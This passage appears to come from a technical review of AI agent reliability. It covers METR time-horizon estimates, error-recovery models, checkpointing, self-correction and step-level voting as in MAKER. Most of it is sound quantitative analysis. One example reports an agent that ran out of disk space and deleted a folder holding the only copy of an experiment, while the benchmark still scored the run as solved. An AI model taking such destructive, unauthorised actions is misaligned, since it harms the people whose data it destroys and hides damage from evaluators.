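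Because of the flat stretch, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's corrections are largest for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs in the data, the different methods give nearly the same horizons, so the finding barely changes recent estimates. Nguyen and Fithian warn, however, that the line may not stay straight for tasks longer than the longest in the data, which takes about 30 hours.

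One of their results favours Hilton's reading. When they plotted each AI's estimated ability, α, on a suitably stretched scale, the values matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's number may therefore work better as a general ability score than as a literal length of time. Duration alone is still an incomplete measure of difficulty, because runs on the same task agree more often than they would if tasks of equal length were equally hard.

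Human completion time may be a much worse predictor of AI success outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found little correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks, and another study with a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant work. Where task duration does not predict success, the logistic curve is almost flat, and small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated time horizon.

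### Uncertainty in the human times

METR fits its curve as if each task's human time were exactly known, although that time often comes from a handful of attempts or an expert's estimate. Errors in these times flatten the curve. If a task labeled as four hours would take most engineers one, an agent that solves it adds a success at four hours that belongs at one hour. A task labeled too short adds failures among the short tasks. METR expects such noise to make 80% horizons too short in general and 50% horizons too long for the most capable models. One correction would shorten the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

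A flatter curve also has a lower Weibull k, so measurement error could contribute to the apparent decline in the hazard. If an agent had a constant hazard and the recorded times were off by a typical factor of 2.3, the fitted k would be about 0.84. That would explain only part of the difference between 1 and 0.6.

The factor of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong reanalysis from late November. Horizons would shift by that factor, in either direction, if the human times had a systematic error as large as the spread between people. Including ordinary uncertainty about the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. METR also averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and failed. Accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks are harder for people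 than the recorded times suggest.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all human times are wrong by the same factor, every agent's horizon shifts by that factor, and the ratio between an old agent's horizon and a new one's stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the trend. ErnestScribbler identifies one possible error of this kind. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would make those tasks look shorter than if the people who did the easy tasks had done them. The available data can't rule this out.

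The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate. Readers can use the doubling time to judge whether agents are improving quickly, but the horizon estimate they would use to judge whether a particular agent can do a four-hour job could easily be wrong by a factor of two, even if the assumed shape of the curve is right.

### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Horizons look far shorter in data from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's published data on how agents perform on their own employees' tasks. Naam estimates that the leading models' 80% horizon on METR's scale was 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

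Those ratios exaggerate the difference between benchmark and workplace. The 26.7 hours were converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR. (METR did measure 27 hours in November, but that is a 50% horizon, so the similarity is a coincidence.) The figure also describes the best model available in September, not the models that the companies' data cover. When Naam matches the models, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, which are still very large.

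OpenAI's own publications support the general picture. The company reported in November that its agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). An earlier OpenAI post, *Research acceleration* (2026), shows that success rates generally rose from January to July for tasks of several lengths, but that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Agents work without help on METR's tasks, so OpenAI's figures would be lower under METR's rules.

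The 46% is hard to reconcile with a constant hazard. If OpenAI's 80% horizon is 12 minutes, the half-life would be 37 minutes, and agents would finish only about 4% of three-hour tasks. The 46% and the 12-minute horizon together imply a Weibull k just below 0.5 and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. On this estimate, the internal 50% horizon is about eleven times the 80% horizon, compared with four times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on METR's tasks. The headline ratio therefore depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The 33-fold gap at 80% shrinks to about 12-fold at 50% if the factor of four still holds for newer models on METR's scale.

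We would expect a curve this flat if some requests fail at any length. Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on most work, but 15% of requests are impossible, perhaps because the data a researcher asks for do not exist. Its measured 50% horizon would fall by about a quarter and its 80% horizon by nearly three-quarters. The 80% horizon falls further because, to succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent can fail on only 6% of the possible ones. METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic scorer, which should exclude most impossible requests.

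The methods also differ in other ways. OpenAI uses estimated human times, and an AI classifier decides whether each session succeeded, excluding sessions with an uncertain outcome. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and they may hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. The internal data is still relevant to a company that wants to know how much work it can hand over, but these differences mean that the gap can't be read as an error in METR's measurements. METR measures what an agent can do with a well-specified task, while the internal figures also reflect how often real requests are well specified.

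### From the curve back to per-step accuracy

Calculating per-step accuracy from a time horizon requires assumptions beyond the curve itself, starting with the number of steps in a task that takes a person an hour. Khanal and colleagues found that this number can be several times larger for software work than for document work. If an agent has the same one-hour horizon for both, it succeeds on half the hour-long tasks of each kind. Assuming no error can be undone, the multiplication rule then gives an accuracy of 89% per call for a six-call document task and 97% for a twenty-call software task.

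Recovery changes the answer at least as much. If the software agent never repairs its errors, it makes one on 3.4% of its calls. If it repaired nine out of ten in time, it could make errors on about 34% of its calls and still finish half its tasks. The horizon constrains only the rate of unrepaired errors, so an agent with 97% accuracy and no recovery can have the same curve of success against task length as one with 66% accuracy that repairs nine out of ten errors.

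Even that rate is an average over very different tasks. In the exponential mixture that reproduces METR's curve, an agent with a one-hour horizon has a mean hazard of one failure per hour, but the hazard is below one failure per nine hours for a tenth of the tasks and above two per hour for another tenth. No single per-step accuracy p describes this agent, and pⁿ would give the wrong success rate for most of its tasks.

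Inference in the other direction is more promising. An evaluator who knows p and has estimated how often the agent recovers can predict success at each task length and compare it with the measured curve. The comparison is most informative when the evaluator tests longer versions of the same tasks, as in the HORIZON benchmark. It also requires a full record of each run, showing the step where it went wrong and whether the agent noticed.

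## Detecting and undoing errors

An error makes an agent fail its task only if the agent doesn't undo it in time. Predicting end-to-end success therefore requires knowing the error rate, how quickly the agent repairs its errors, and how quickly unrepaired errors make success impossible.

### The three-state model

The simplest model with both numbers has three states. A run is *clean* if it contains no uncorrected error, *contaminated* if it contains one but can still succeed, and *failed* if it can no longer succeed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean with probability r, the recovery rate, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. Wang and colleagues use this model, with illustrative parameters, to show why recovery matters.

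A contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, and the share that fails is b/(b + r). If errors are rare, the run is clean almost all the time and makes an error on about a fraction q of its steps. It therefore fails at a rate of about

q × b/(b + r)

per step. With q = 0.03, b = 0.05 and r = 0.45, one error in ten is fatal, so the failure rate is 0.003 per step, a tenth of the error rate. The exact long-run rate is 0.00285, because the model counts no new errors while a run is contaminated.

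| Recovery rate r | Errors that end in failure | Runs not failed after 100 steps | Runs clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 31% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 17% | 64% | 58% |
| 0.45 | 10% | 76% | 71% |

All four agents in the table have a per-step accuracy of 97% in a clean run. With no recovery, the share of clean runs is 0.97 to the power 100, as the multiplication rule predicts.

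When r is much larger than b, the failure rate is close to q × b/r. Halving the error rate q, halving b or doubling the recovery rate r then each roughly halves the failure rate, so a developer can pick whichever is easiest. When r is much smaller than b, doubling r has little effect.

A single recovery rate can hide which errors cause the most failures. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) splits the contaminated state into syntax errors, which the program running the tool call rejects, and errors of meaning, which run silently. Suppose two-thirds of an agent's errors are syntax errors, with r = 0.45, and one-third are errors of meaning, with r = 0.05, while b is 0.05 for both. Then 23% of all errors are fatal, and errors of meaning cause 71% of the failures. Using the average recovery rate in the formula would predict that only 14% of errors are fatal.

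### How often agents recover

Most published recovery figures are the share of errors that the agent eventually undoes, not a rate per step. This share corresponds to r/(b + r) in the model.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents using desktop software and websites. Two language models proposed the labels and three researchers checked every one. The agents undid 54.8% of the errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet undid 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 undid 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 undid 65.9%.

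Recovery rates in other settings are near the lower end of that range. In *GTAGym* (2026), agents playing a video game recovered from 179 of 565 first errors (31.7%) within ten decisions. Two web agents in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) recovered from about 36% and 31% of their departures from a human's path, although a departure is not necessarily an error. The worked example assumes that the agent repairs nine errors in ten, which is optimistic for all of these agents.

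The repair times do not fit a constant recovery rate. In Duan and colleagues' desktop runs, the median repair took two steps. If r and b were constant, we would expect the slowest of 600 repairs to take roughly 20 steps, but it took 78. Either errors become harder to repair the longer they last, or some errors are harder to repair from the start.

Task success also depends less closely on undoing errors than the model predicts. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they had undone all their labelled errors, 18.0% when they had undone some, and 20.6% when they had undone none. In the model, an agent with an uncorrected error can't finish the task, so some of the labelled errors must have been harmless. The 40% of fully repaired runs that still failed may contain errors that the annotators missed, or the agents may have run out of steps. Easy tasks also account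 for part of the gap between 60.0% and 20.6%, since they make both repairs and success more likely.

A stricter definition counts a run as recovered only if the agent makes a mistake and still solves the task. By this measure, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* that agents recovered in 30.5% of runs with a mistake, across software engineering, command-line work and bioinformatics. In 38.5% of the runs, the agent never noticed the error. Zhao and colleagues' counts imply a similar rate of about 27%, based on about 430 successful runs that contained an error and 1,184 failed runs. The two results are not independent evidence, because both rely heavily on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

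The share of runs in which an agent undoes every error is lower than the share of errors it undoes, because a run can contain several errors. If an agent has a two-thirds chance of undoing each error, independently of the others, and makes three errors in a run, it undoes all three only about 30% of the time.

### Fitting a chain to recorded runs

The three-state model is a small *Markov chain*, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a method for estimating a larger chain from an agent's recorded runs:

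1. Describe each step by features such as the type of tool and whether the step is a retry, and group similar steps into states such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry".
2. Count how often each state leads to each other state, to success and to failure.
3. Add one to every count, so that no transition gets a probability of zero just because the data lack it, and convert the counts to probabilities.

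Let Q be the table of probabilities of moving between working states, R the list of probabilities of finishing successfully from each of them, and s the starting state. The chance of success within d steps is

s(I + Q + Q² + … + Q^(d−1))R

where I is the identity matrix. Each term is the chance that the agent is still working after a given number of steps and then succeeds. For a chain with a single working state, the sum is easy to calculate by hand. If the agent finishes successfully with probability 0.06 at each step and fails with probability 0.02, it succeeds within 10 steps 42% of the time, within 30 steps 69% of the time, and eventually 75% of the time. A developer could use such a curve to decide whether a higher step limit is worth paying for.

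The method includes two tests of whether the chain fits. One compares the predicted distribution of success times with the observed one. The other checks whether the next state depends on the previous state as well as the current one. Both are necessary, because on 15 artificial datasets with this longer memory, the first test never rejected the chain and the second always did.

The predictions were accurate in the main experiment. For seven simulated agent systems, the method fitted a chain to 200 runs and predicted the success curve of another 200. The largest gap between the predicted and observed curves was 5.3 percentage points, about as much as chance would produce with samples of that size. But the simulated runs came from a true Markov chain, so the experiment shows only that the method can recover a chain where one exists. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves recorded benchmark runs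 to future work. Real runs may well violate the Markov assumption, because tasks differ in difficulty and an agent's accuracy can change as its context fills up.

### Checkpoints and restarts

The number of steps an error adds also depends on how much correct work the agent has to repeat. Suppose an agent notices every error immediately and can undo it, has a per-step accuracy of p = 0.99, and needs 500 correct steps.

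If the agent saves its state after every right step, it repeats only the step that went wrong. Let A be the expected number of attempts at one step. The agent makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it is back where it started, so A = 1 + (1 − p)A, which gives A = 1/p. For n steps the total is

n/p = 500/0.99 ≈ 505

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to a system in which a language model writes code and proofs and a verifier checks them. If each of four stages succeeds with probability at least δ per attempt, the expected total number of attempts is at most 4/δ. The results of 90,000 trials agreed closely with the formula, but the trials were simulations that drew the number of attempts from the same distribution the theory assumes, so they confirm the arithmetic without testing how any language model behaves.

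If the agent instead has to restart from the beginning after every error, it needs 500 right steps in a row. Let E_k be the expected number of attempts to get k in a row. To reach k + 1, the agent first has to reach k and then attempt one more step, and with probability 1 − p it has to do everything again:

E_(k+1) = E_k + 1 + (1 − p)E_(k+1)

so E_(k+1) = (E_k + 1)/p. Starting from E_0 = 0, this gives

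E_n = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pⁿ = (p^(−n) − 1)/(1 − p)

which is about 15,100 for 500 steps, thirty times as many as with checkpoints. For 1,000 steps, the agent would need about 1,010 attempts with checkpoints and 2.3 million without.

Most of the benefit comes from having any checkpoints at all:

| Checkpoint after every | Expected attempts for 500 right steps |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 505 |
| 10 steps | 529 |
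| 50 steps | 653 |
| 100 steps | 866 |
| Never | 15,120 |

With a checkpoint every m steps, an agent repeats about m/2 steps on average after an error. If saving the state takes as long as c steps, the least total time is lost when m is about √(2c/(1 − p)), which is 14 steps for a per-step accuracy p of 0.99 and c = 1. Correcting a brain-computer speller with a backspace also preserves every correct letter, unless the backspace itself goes wrong.

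### Errors noticed late or never

Checks miss some errors, and a checkpoint then saves those errors along with the correct work. If a check after each step catches a share c of errors, the agent keeps a wrong step with probability of about (1 − p)(1 − c), and the multiplication rule applies to these missed errors. At p = 0.99, an agent with no checks completes 0.7% of 500-step tasks without an error. It completes 60% with a check that catches 90% of errors, and 95% with one that catches 99%. Rejecting a correct step mostly just adds time.

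*MarkovSim* (2026) reports on 18 runs of an agent that builds computer simulations and adds each step to the saved model only after the step has passed its own check. Eight faults got past these checks, and repairing them took 17 of the 134 repairs in the experiment. Both failed runs had at least one of these faults. Two of the eight were in the plan, which lacked a detail that a later step needed. A stricter check on each step would not have caught them, because the agent had carried out the planned step correctly.

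Late detection can add little work. If the agent notices each error ten steps after making it and knows where it occurred, it needs about 556 step attempts to finish the 500-step task instead of 505. But it must have kept a checkpoint from before the error and must recognise that later checkpoints contain the error, because going back to the latest one would restore it.

Finding the first mistake in a failed run is hard even for current models. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on long failed runs, and the best located it in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, did better after training on mistakes that people had marked.

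Some errors also become unrecoverable before they show any visible sign. In half of the failed coding runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7, and half were beyond recovery by about step 12. The first visible sign typically appeared around step 16. The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step, but in 239 of the 1,184 runs it was more than ten. When a separate model monitored the runs as they unfolded, 82% of its warnings were correct, but it caught at most 28.8% of the runs that were already lost and rarely warned before the point of no return. Giving this model the task's requirements raised the share it caught from 18.2% to 28.8%, since an agent can ignore a requirement without producing an error message.

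Some actions allow no recovery at all. If a fraction u of errors is irreversible from the start, the failure rate in the three-state model becomes about

q × (u + (1 − u) × b/(b + r))

With the earlier values and u = 0.05, the rate rises from 0.003 to 0.0044 per step. Better recovery cannot bring it below q × u, or 0.0015. For an agent that already recovers well, preventing irreversible actions, for example by asking a person to approve them, may therefore help more than faster repairs.

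Returning to a checkpoint can add a new error, because it restores the agent's memory and files but not the outside world. An agent that has sent a payment and then returns to an earlier state may send it again. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation message duplicated the action in 53% of trials. They cite another benchmark in which an *idempotency key*, a unique label attached to each request so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

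A success score may not show damage of this kind. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find. The folder held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark scored the run as solved.

### Evidence that agents did not use

An agent can fail to undo an error because nothing reveals it, or because the agent doesn't act on what it sees. Wang and colleagues tried to separate these cases in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. Claude, a language model, annotated every run according to a written protocol. Humans also labeled the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 59% of those, Claude placed the error's origin within one step of the human label.

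The errors began early, at a median of 18% of the way through those 88 runs. In 72% of all 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. One checking agent, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed the next action but kept the false assumption behind it, so the same problem returned.

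These figures are not recovery rates, because Wang and colleagues sampled only failed runs, and for each one the annotator recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. An error that the agents had fully repaired could not qualify, so the recorded errors were unrepaired almost by definition. The agents did repair other errors in the same runs. In 11 runs, the human label was on an earlier step than the annotator's, and most of those earlier steps were real errors that the agents later fixed.

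The 72% and 88% figures are more informative, though the annotating model had the full record and knew that every run had failed, which makes contradictions easier to recognise. Some of the failures also had little to do with the agents' judgement. Most of the sample came from a collection of 184 runs, and the model provider's content filter cut 26 of these short. In 25 of those 26, the harness printed a final answer that no agent had given.

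Comparing failed runs with successful ones gives better evidence that acting on error signals matters. Zhao and colleagues found visible error signals in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Agents acted on at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed ones. Task difficulty could explain part of the gap, because an agent that doesn't understand the problem may not know how to respond to the signal.

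The annotator judged that restoring a checkpoint from just before the error would alone have rescued 35 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs. In another 56, the annotator judged that the agents would have repeated the error because the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule. Nobody reran the agents to test these judgements.

### Retrying with the failed attempt in the context

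An agent that fails a whole task can try again, but the failed attempt often remains in its context. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models the effect with two success rates: s₀ for the first attempt, and s₁ for any attempt made with a failed one in view. The agent fails K times in a row only if the first attempt fails and so do the K − 1 contaminated ones, so the chance of at least one success is

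1 − (1 − s₀)(1 − s₁)^(K−1)

Yang's example is Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of the tasks in a bug-fixing benchmark on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. The formula gives 81.2% if s₁ is 11.3%:

1 − 0.239 × 0.887² = 0.812

On this reading, a failed attempt in the context lowers the chance of success from 76% to 11%. If an attempt has eight steps, as Yang assumes, the error rate per step rises from 3.4% to 23.9%.

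Yang calculated s₁ from the same 81.2% that the formula then reproduces, so the close fit is not evidence for the model. Differences in task difficulty explain the numbers equally well. If the agent had a 94% chance of solving each of 81% of the tasks and no chance on the rest, three fresh attempts would give the same two results. Yang's other examples show that this explanation is realistic. USEagent went from 33.2% to 49.5% over five attempts, while independent attempts would have reached 86.7%. Contamination can't explain that shortfall, because each attempt started fresh.

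A direct test would be to have an agent retry the tasks it had failed, with the old context in half of the retries and without it in the other half. Keeping the old context may plausibly do some harm, since experiments by Sinha and colleagues found that wrong answers in the history made later answers less accurate in several models.

Yang concludes that clearing the context always helps, but the proof assumes that s₁ is below s₀. A failed attempt can also contain useful information, such as a cause the agent has already ruled out. Duan and colleagues found that after undoing one error, agents undid 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of those of other types. Experience within a run may therefore help, though the types of error that recur may just be easier to fix.

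Yang's formula for the best number of steps per attempt is unreliable because its derivation uses the chance of success where it should use the chance of failure. With a budget of 100 steps, no contamination and an error rate of 12% per step, it gives ten attempts of ten steps, and at least one of them succeeds 96% of the time. But if the task could be done in one step, as the formula allows, at least one of 100 single-step attempts would almost certainly succeed.

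### Self-correction without outside feedback

Test results and error messages give an agent new information. In *intrinsic self-correction*, a model reviews its own answer without such information. The best-known early study of this is Huang, Chen and colleagues' *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). Li writes in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) that the study showed models could not reliably correct their reasoning without an external source of truth. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that revision can even make reasoning worse.

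Revision can do harm because the model also reconsiders answers that were right. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) gives the exact condition. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong at first, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision lowers the error rate only if

e × f > (1 − e) × d

The more accurate a model is, the smaller the share of right answers it can spoil before revision raises its error rate. If each round of revision fixes a fraction f of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction d of the right ones, the error rate approaches d/(d + f) over many rounds, whatever its starting point. With f at 30% and d at 2%, it approaches 6.25%, so revision would help a model that starts with 30% errors but hurt one that starts with 5%.

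Li tested three older models on 500 school mathematics problems, and then asked each to check and correct the solutions it had got wrong:

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong solutions | Corrected without help | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 16.7% | 6–35% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 29.1% | 22–37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 26.8% | 20–34% |

The most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls the "accuracy-correction paradox". Li argues that this happens because stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, while weaker models make more arithmetic mistakes that can be caught by rechecking.

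The evidence for the paradox is thin. It rests on three models, and the strongest corrected 5 of its 30 errors, so the confidence intervals overlap widely. The models also faced different errors. The 30 problems that DeepSeek-Chat got wrong are probably hard for any model, while the other two had many easier problems to correct. Comparing all three on the same problems would show whether the stronger model is really worse at correction. The explanation also depends on the models' own descriptions of their errors, which no person checked.

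Li asked only about wrong solutions, so the experiment doesn't measure d, the share of right answers that revision spoils, and can't show whether revision would help overall. DeepSeek-Chat's corrections would raise its accuracy by one percentage point, but spoiling 1.1% of its right answers would cancel that gain. GPT-3.5 Turbo would have to spoil 13.6% of its right answers to cancel its own gain. There is therefore more reason to leave a strong model's answers alone, even if the paradox turns out to be an accident of the sample.

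Recognising an error and correcting it were also different abilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% but corrected 29%, perhaps because solving a problem again can fix an error the model never noticed. A high detection score means little on its own, since a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%.

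Outside feedback can make up for poor detection. Rahman and colleagues found that software-engineering agents often overlooked their mistakes but recovered anyway because the environment exposed them. Computer-use agents noticed problems more often but lacked such feedback and stayed stuck. The feedback needs to be explicit for agents to notice errors reliably. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with deliberately faulty tools, in which agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

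Training can also improve self-correction. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes methods that use reinforcement learning to teach models to check and correct their own answers, so the early negative results are not a permanent limit.

The paradox also doesn't seem to apply to agents that can see the results of their actions. Duan and colleagues compared three models on desktop tasks where all three made errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 undid 64.4% of its errors, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet undid 43.8%.

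## Voting and shared causes of failure

An agent can undo only the errors it notices, but voting can stop an error before the agent acts on it. The harness has the model answer the same step several times, then carries out the answer that wins the vote.

In 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann proved that a machine made of unreliable parts can be reliable as a whole if it repeats each operation and takes the majority result. Edward Moore and Claude Shannon published a similar result the same year for relays, which are electrically operated switches. A large enough network of relays can act as one relay of any desired reliability, as long as each relay is more likely to close when it should than when it shouldn't.

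### A majority of three

Suppose three votes on a step are independent and each is right with probability p. The majority is right if all three votes are right (p³) or exactly two are (3p²(1 − p)), which adds up to

3p² − 2p³

If each vote on a step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of three votes is right 99.97% of the time. This raises the chance of a 100-step run without mistakes from 37% to 97%, using three times the compute.

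Voting helps only if the single votes are accurate enough. When there are two possible answers and each vote is right 40% of the time, a majority of three independent votes is right only 35% of the time. With many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, but it still has to be more common than any wrong one. The errors must also fall on different steps. If all three votes are wrong on the same 1% of steps, the majority is wrong on them too.

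Voting on steps works much better than voting on finished tasks. An agent that completes 37% of its 100-step runs without a mistake would have at least two flawless runs out of three only 30% of the time.

Von Neumann also allowed for errors in the component that counts the votes. If that component errs once in a thousand operations, the result can't be more reliable than that. In an agent's harness, ordinary code can compare the answers with almost no errors, unless a model has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

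### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes MAKER, a system that uses voting at every step of a very long task. Researchers at Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made all of them correctly using gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering.

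Each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The prompt contains no long history, so the model can't pick up a pattern from earlier wrong answers the way models did in the running-total experiment of Sinha and colleagues. A wrong position would still pass to the next call, and MAKER can't go back.

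The harness collects answers to each step until one answer has k more votes than any other. The researchers set k to 3, so every step took at least three calls and the whole task took more than three million.

MAKER also discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format and asks again. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Long answers were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it had a larger effect on how often several votes were wrong on the same step. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. The actual number was much higher when the harness accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting, and stricter filtering reduced it.

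### Why the right answer wins

The formula for voting with a lead of k comes from an old problem about gamblers who play until one of them is ruined. Assume the worst case, in which every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and turn every right vote into a wrong one and vice versa. The mirrored sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This holds for every such pair of sequences, so the odds that the right answer wins are (p/(1 − p))^k to 1, and its probability of winning is

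1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Each vote moves the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so a decision takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. For a model with p = 0.99, every extra vote of lead makes a wrong decision 99 times rarer:

| Required lead k | Wrong decisions | 50% length | Success over a million steps | Votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 69 steps | effectively 0 | 1 |
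| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 6,800 steps | effectively 0 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 673,000 steps | 36% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 67 million steps | 99% | 4.08 |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total number of votes grows in proportion to s ln s. At a per-step accuracy p of 0.99, a 90% chance of end-to-end success requires a lead of 4 votes for a million steps and 7 for a trillion. The number of votes rises much faster as p approaches one half. For a million steps, a model with 90% accuracy needs about 10 votes per step, and one with 60% accuracy about 200.

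Voting would be impractical if each call covered many moves. With 1,000 moves per call and 99% accuracy per move, only about one answer in 23,000 would be right throughout, and the harness would have to keep sampling until several of those correct answers agreed. According to the researchers' formula, the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

Before choosing a model, the researchers measured error rates and found that they hardly changed with the number of disks. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini was by far the cheapest of the proprietary models for the whole task, saving thousands of dollars. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have cost even less, but the researchers judged the service that ran it less dependable. For their target of 95% success, k = 3 is the smallest sufficient lead when the per-step error rate is between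 0.02% and 0.37%, so MAKER did not need an unusually accurate model.

### What the puzzle supplied

The prompt gave the model a rule to follow, so the model did not have to plan. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk. A few lines of ordinary code can follow this rule perfectly. The researchers chose the puzzle to study execution separately from planning, and Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes MAKER as executing a known plan, with planning and generating ideas as the next goals.

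The puzzle also had a natural definition of a step, and the harness could compare answers character by character. The sales-report repair would have neither advantage at step 6, where the agent settles on a cause. Two correct diagnoses could use different words, so an exact comparison would count them as different answers. A second model could judge whether they agree, but its mistakes would limit how reliable the vote could be. The most obvious diagnosis could also be wrong, and more votes would only confirm it.

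Exact comparison may even have helped MAKER on its most difficult step, which took 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In some samples, the model read one list from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Two of the published answers contain this wrong move but write the resulting position differently, so the harness counted them as different answers and split the votes for that move. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew extra samples.

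Before the full run, the researchers tested for repeated errors by running the model twice on the same 10,000 steps. No step was wrong both times. This is weak evidence of independence, since each run probably contained only about ten errors. If every error had a 10% chance of recurring, there would still be no repeats about a third of the time. The million correct decisions are much better evidence, but only for this puzzle.

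### Less regular tasks

The researchers also tried a more general version of MAKER on multiplication. The agents proposed ways to split the problem, voted on the split, solved the parts and voted on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every tested pair of five-digit numbers and reached 95% on six-digit pairs. The system had to find its own steps, but every answer was still a number that code could compare.

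Dividing a task as finely as possible can also shift the difficulty to the step that combines the results. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compared five ways of dividing a tax decision among agents, without voting. The finest division produced 46 wrong decisions, compared with 34 for each of two intermediate divisions. In 39 of the 46, the first mistake came at the final subtask, where an agent with a very narrow role had to reconcile all the earlier results.

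Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested voting on a harder puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Two blocks of n coloured pieces sit at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, and they have to swap places by sliding and jumping. Each call again covered one move, with the strategy in the prompt, and an answer needed a lead of three votes. The table compares this method with LEAD, their own alternative:

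| Pieces per colour | Moves | o4-mini, voting | o4-mini, LEAD | GPT-5.2, voting | GPT-5.2, LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% | – | – |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% | – | – |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | – | – | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | – | – | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | – | – | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | – | – | 0% | 80% |

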